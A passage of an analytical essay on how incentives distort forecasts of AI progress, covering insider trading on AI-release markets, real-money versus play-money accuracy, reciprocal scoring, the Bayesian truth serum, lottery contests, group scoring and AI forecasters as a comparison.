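An anonymous account is also useful to someone who wants to trade on confidential information. Markets on AI releases are large enough to make this tempting. One 2025 market on when Google would release its Gemini 3.0 model drew 3,568 traders and about $6 million in trades, according to Struct's market data page *Will Gemini 3.0 be released by November 30?*

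In the days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that a new OpenAI model would come out by 13 December. The Information reported that four of them made over $13,000 in total. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser that year, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, according to the head of the data company Unusual Whales, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In November 2023, two days after Sam Altman was removed from OpenAI, another new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet again.

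Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. These patterns don't prove that anyone leaked information. Rumours about AI releases spread widely, and an analyst who searches a large market for new accounts that won will find some that were lucky. A useful comparison would be the number of equally new accounts that bet heavily on launches that didn't happen.

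OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets, though it didn't disclose the trades. In May 2026 the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2026), filed a complaint against a Google employee over bets on the company's list of the year's top searches, rather than on an AI release. He also faces criminal charges. Prosecutors allege that he made more than $1.2 million under the name "AlphaRaccoon", according to heise online's *Insider Trading*.

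Investigators without legal powers find such traders harder to identify. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes an attempt to trace the money behind suspicious bets on Polymarket, whose global site doesn't require customers to identify themselves. The trail ended at wallets that pool many users' funds. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, summarises a systematic study of informed trading. It includes the OpenAI browser among its examples and argues that such cases challenge laws designed for shares and futures.

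Insider trading differs from the other problems with AI forecasts because an employee who bets on a secret launch date moves the price towards the truth. Prediction markets at first indicated that they would welcome informed bets. But the people on the other side of these bets lose money, and if they expect to keep losing, they may quit, leaving fewer people to correct other errors. Insiders also can't do much to improve forecasts on long-run questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2040, because no AI company has a secret date for releasing it.

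### Play money against real money

Real money makes expressive forecasts expensive and lets other traders profit by correcting them. Play money has some of the same effect because users care about their balances, so the important question for a market designer is how much accuracy real money adds over play money.

In the best-known study of real versus play money, Emile Servan-Schreiber, Justin Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared prices for 208 American football games in the 2003–04 season on TradeSports, where people bet dollars, and NewsFutures, where they bet play money. The two markets were about equally accurate. The researchers suggested that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also lets anyone bring a large sum to the market, whereas people on a play-money site mostly have to predict well before they have much to bet.

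Football may be unusually easy for play-money markets to forecast, since fans follow injuries and form without being paid to. E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz (2006) compared play-money and real-money markets on a wider range of events and found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate outside sport.

Newer evidence doesn't settle the matter. Servan-Schreiber still argued in 2026 that prediction markets can work without money. Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets had broadly similar effects with play money and with a currency redeemable for dollars. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a founder who said his AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose forecasters lost money are less likely to mention it, but nobody could make that return in a market whose prices were nearly always right. There still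 seems to be no matched comparison of play-money and real-money prices on AI questions.

Real-money betting can also give people a financial reason to mislead one another. In 2017 a group calling itself Delphi Analytica published a dubious poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. On PredictIt, a US political betting site, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Sempere and Lawsen quote an account in which a political scientist suspected that the pollsters mainly wanted to fool the press, with profit as a second motive. A fake benchmark result could move prices in an AI market in the same way.

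### Caps, fees and waiting

A cap on stakes stops one rich enthusiast from setting the price, but it also limits what anyone can earn by correcting it. For years PredictIt let each trader stake no more than $850 on a contract, and charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. If a contract trades at 40 cents when the true chance is 30%, a trader who knows this and stakes the full $850 on "no" can expect to make about $142 before fees, but only $54 after them. At a price of 35 cents, he would expect to lose about $11 after fees, so he would leave the error uncorrected.

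The cost of waiting matters more for AI questions that take many years to resolve. Suppose a "yes" share pays $1 in 14 years if AGI has arrived by then, and the market pays no interest. If traders can safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in 14 years is worth 58 cents to them today. Someone who believes the chance is 30% will pay at most 17 cents for "yes". She will pay at most 40 cents for "no", so she won't bet against AGI until the price of "yes" rises above 60 cents.

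A trader who believes the probability is 30% has no reason to buy and hold either side at any price between 17 and 60 cents. Enthusiasts could keep the price at 50 cents, or sceptics could keep it at 20, and traders who believe 30% would not bet against them. For a question that resolves in one year, the range is only 29 to 33 cents.

A trader who expects others to eventually agree with her can sell early, so the price may not stay wrong for all 14 years. Paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi began to do in 2024, also removes much of the problem.

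### Sealed answers and the LEAP panel

*Private elicitation* means collecting forecasts so that neither other forecasters nor the public can link them to a person. Its simplest form of protection is the sealed first estimate, which everyone submits before seeing anyone else's. The organiser can then let people discuss and revise their answers while keeping a record of what each person first thought. The Estimize experiments support this approach, and Metaculus does something similar when it hides the community prediction at first. But sealing can't undo the influence of essays and forum threads that people had already read.

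The Forecasting Research Institute collects AI forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel launched in 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions for comparison. Participants complete a survey roughly once a month, giving probabilities or ranges and explaining their reasoning. The institute publishes each group's median and spread, along with extracts from the explanations. Readers can see what AI company staff expect as a group, but not any particular employee's answers.

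A LEAP participant therefore has little to gain from the public by shading her forecast, though the institute still knows who she is. She can try to support her side, but one extreme answer hardly moves the median of a large group. Repeated questions are a weak point because participants can look up the median from the first time LEAP asked, so their later answers are no longer independent of one another the way sealed answers are.

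### Paying people to predict one another

Privacy alone gives people no reason to work hard on a question that won't resolve for decades. *Reciprocal scoring* tries to give them one by splitting forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. In Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, this is the main proposal for testing forecasters on questions with no outcome to score.

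Suppose the other group's median probability of AGI by 2040 is 35%, and the penalty is the squared distance from that median. A forecaster who says 40% loses 0.0025, and one who says 60% loses 0.0625. Both learn their penalties within days. If they expect the other group to be careful and honest, their best guess at its median should be close to their best guess at the truth.

The method works only if that expectation holds. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if all three give the same number. They could answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if all three choose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it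 too to win.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten figures for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes on accuracy. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. A third could win them only in a random draw. The typical forecaster was more accurate in the first group than in the third by 0.19 standard deviations, and in the second group than in the third by 0.18. The small gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring by outcomes.

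So people can work as hard to predict a panel's forecast as to predict the outcome itself, at least when they expect the panel to be nearly right. But few people are attached to a particular oil price, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a question that divides people into camps. If a forecaster expects the other group to say 50% because its members like to sound alarmed, reciprocal scoring rewards her for saying 50% too. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong track records, but even they can share an error. Superforecasters put the chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and anyone paid to predict their forecast would have done best by giving the same number.

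### How reciprocal scoring can reward conformity

The method can also suppress evidence among people who have no side to support. Mara's audience gave a milestone a 30% chance, and her tests raised her own estimate to 39%. Now put her in a reciprocal contest where everyone in the other group has run similar tests, each right 60% of the time. In a large, honest group, most tests will be right, so the median will be 39% if the milestone is going to happen and 22% if it isn't. Mara's best guess at the median is

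0.39 × 39% + 0.61 × 22% ≈ 29%.

If her tests had pointed to "no", her best guess would have been 26%. Her test results therefore change her best guess by 17 points but change what she should report by only three. The members of the other group have the same incentive, so their median will reflect their evidence less than an honest median would, which gives Mara even less reason to use her tests. If everyone follows this reasoning fully, they all report the same number whatever their tests show.

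Karger and colleagues have a proof that honest reporting is best, but it assumes that forecasters begin with no shared expectation about the answer. People who forecast AGI share a great deal, including the Metaculus date. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2014 result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, who showed that paying two people to agree brings out their common knowledge but not what only one of them knows.

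Large teams that share information freely are a partial remedy. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, so someone who has read it can safely take it into account. Large teams don't help when the information is a hunch or a test result that nobody else can obtain.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. Superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, and AI specialists' was 2046. According to Hadshar, Metaculus users at the time expected an easier version by 2028 and a harder one by 2040. The superforecasters' dates became more alike during the tournament, which may partly reflect a rule that rewarded agreement. Their spread also shrank, by 42%, when they forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.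 But the AI specialists' spread on that question roughly tripled under the same rule, so the incentive to agree wasn't overwhelming, though only five specialists answered.

### A score for surprisingly common answers

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method that doesn't reward people for agreeing with the majority. Each respondent gives her answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. It earns log(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the share who gave that answer and *y* is the geometric average of the predictions of that share. She earns a separate reward for predicting the shares well.

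If 40% of a panel answer "yes" to AGI by 2040, but the panel predicted that only 25% would, each "yes" scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each "no" scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted.

Honest answers score best under this rule because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2040 will usually give a higher estimate than a sceptic of how many people share that view. She therefore expects the panel to underestimate how common her view is, which makes her honest answer the one most likely to be surprisingly common.

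The proof requires a large panel whose members start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have since learned. Two AI camps that trust different sources may not meet that condition. A camp could also cheat by agreeing to answer "yes" while predicting that few people will. Since most respondents can't easily check the formula, they have to trust the organiser's claim that honesty is the best strategy.

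Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, which found that Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe a related method called choice matching, which rewards a respondent according to how well other people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's responses. Neither method has an established record on AI timelines. As with any payment, the rewards would have to be worth more to a forecaster than the pleasure of taking a side.

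### Lotteries that reward honesty

Contests need a different repair, because a prize for the best score encourages gambling. In the lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed, each of *n* contestants gets a score *R* between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus her Brier score. Contestant *i* then wins with probability

*fᵢ* = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*Rᵢ* − the average *R* of the others).

Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls with her accuracy relative to the others. She can't control their scores, so her chance of winning is highest when her own expected score is, which means reporting what she believes. (Dividing each score by the total might seem simpler, but the total depends on the outcome, and contestants would then lean towards the less likely one.)

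In Nora's contest with nine others who all believed the probability was 30%, reporting 29% raised her chance of winning from 10% to 70%. Under the lottery, reporting 29% lowers her chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, and reporting 0% lowers it from 10% to 9.1%.

The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. Nobody's chance of winning can be more than double an equal share, so even a perfect forecaster wins a ten-person contest at most 20% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no other truthful rule picks the better of two forecasters more often in a contest with one question.

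The second version does better over many questions. It holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. If one forecaster knows each event's true chance, which is always either 10% or 90%, and her rival always says 50%, she wins each lottery 58% of the time. She would win the prize about 69% of the time with ten questions and 95% with a hundred. But this version guarantees honesty only if contestants see the questions as unrelated, which is rarely true of AI milestones. If all the questions had the same answer, no rule could reliably find the best forecaster, however many questions there were.

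The organiser of a lottery also needs to check entrants' identities. If Nora joins the ten-person contest under ten names, there are 19 entries, and she has a 53% chance of winning if all the entries are equally accurate. Sempere and Lawsen also warn that a lottery won't stop someone who values a high rank more than the prize. If the organiser still publishes the scores, that person has as much reason to gamble as before.

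### Scoring a group together

To stop rivals from keeping evidence to themselves, Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a selected group of forecasters according to the accuracy of the group's joint forecast. Everyone in the group then gains when one member shares what she knows.

Scoring the group's average forecast greatly reduces the penalty for taking a side. If ten people, including Nora, all believe 30% and she enters 60%, their average rises to 33%, and the group's expected Brier score worsens by 0.0009. If they split the payment equally, her share of that loss is 0.00009. With an individual score, the same exaggeration would worsen her expected score by 0.09, a thousand times as much. Her colleagues may notice and object, but then she again has an audience and a reason to stay close to their views.

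Sempere and Lawsen also sketch a rule that pays people for their own accuracy as well as the group's, which restores much of the individual cost of an inaccurate forecast. The rule is unattractive to funders because the organiser would have to pay out the scores directly instead of dividing a fixed prize, and so couldn't set the budget in advance.

### Machines as a comparison

AI forecasters don't have friends to impress or careers to protect, and they are now good enough to serve as a standard. According to de Neufville, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with a company that builds such agents, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

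AI forecasts are also cheap. Alexander paid $8 for one that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. It gave a 7% chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040, compared with 8.8% from another company's agent and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because the models' errors are more alike. If forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n* times that of one forecast. At the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.3. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6. Spiro tested older models that were far less accurate than today's agents, so the current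 correlation could be quite different.

A forecaster with no motive to exaggerate can still be biased. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Across five subject areas, their errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of Metaculus users before ChatGPT. Five areas are too few to establish much, but Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. If people exaggerate AI timelines in what they publish, a model trained on their writing may repeat the exaggeration.

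The companies behind these agents also have reputations. De Neufville's company, Preseen, came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a company that wants to advertise a high rank has the same reason to gamble as a person does. A machine is more useful as a fixed reference. If a group's public forecasts change but those of a machine with the same public information do not, public news is a less likely explanation, though the group may still have learned something privately or understood the news better than the machine did.

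### Designs and motives

In the table, "tested" marks an effect that researchers have measured, mostly on subjects other than AI. "Proved" marks a mathematical result that depends on its assumptions, and "conjecture" marks everything else.

| Design | Expressive motive | Reputational motive | Copying or conformity | Gambling to win a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden names | Remains (tested on political facts) | Weakens if people can't reveal themselves later (conjecture) | Little change (conjecture) | Weakens if winners stay unnamed (conjecture) |
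| Real money | Often weakens (tested on political and economic questions) | Weakens unless the bet is public (conjecture) | Arbitrary prices can persist (tested on Manifold) | Weakens if traders care only about profit (conjecture) |
| Sealed first answers | Remains (conjecture) | Remains unless names are hidden (conjecture) | Weakens (tested on company earnings) | Little change (conjecture) |
| Reciprocal scoring | Weakens unless the panel shares the bias (conjecture) | Weakens if answers are private (conjecture) | Can strengthen (proved) | Remains if only the top scores win (conjecture) |
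| Bayesian truth serum | Weakens if the payment is large enough (conjecture) | Weakens if answers are private (conjecture) | Honesty can beat conformity (proved) | Remains if only the top scores win (conjecture) |
| Lottery prizes | Weakens slightly (conjecture) | Remains if scores are public (conjecture) | Little change (conjecture) | Disappears if only the prize matters (proved) |
| Group scores | Can strengthen (conjecture) | Shifts towards impressing the group (conjecture) | Can strengthen (conjecture) | Weakens within the group (conjecture) |
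| Machine forecasters | None of their own, but may repeat human bias (conjecture) | None of their own, but their makers have one (conjecture) | Errors strongly correlated (tested on older models) | Makers may gamble (conjecture) |
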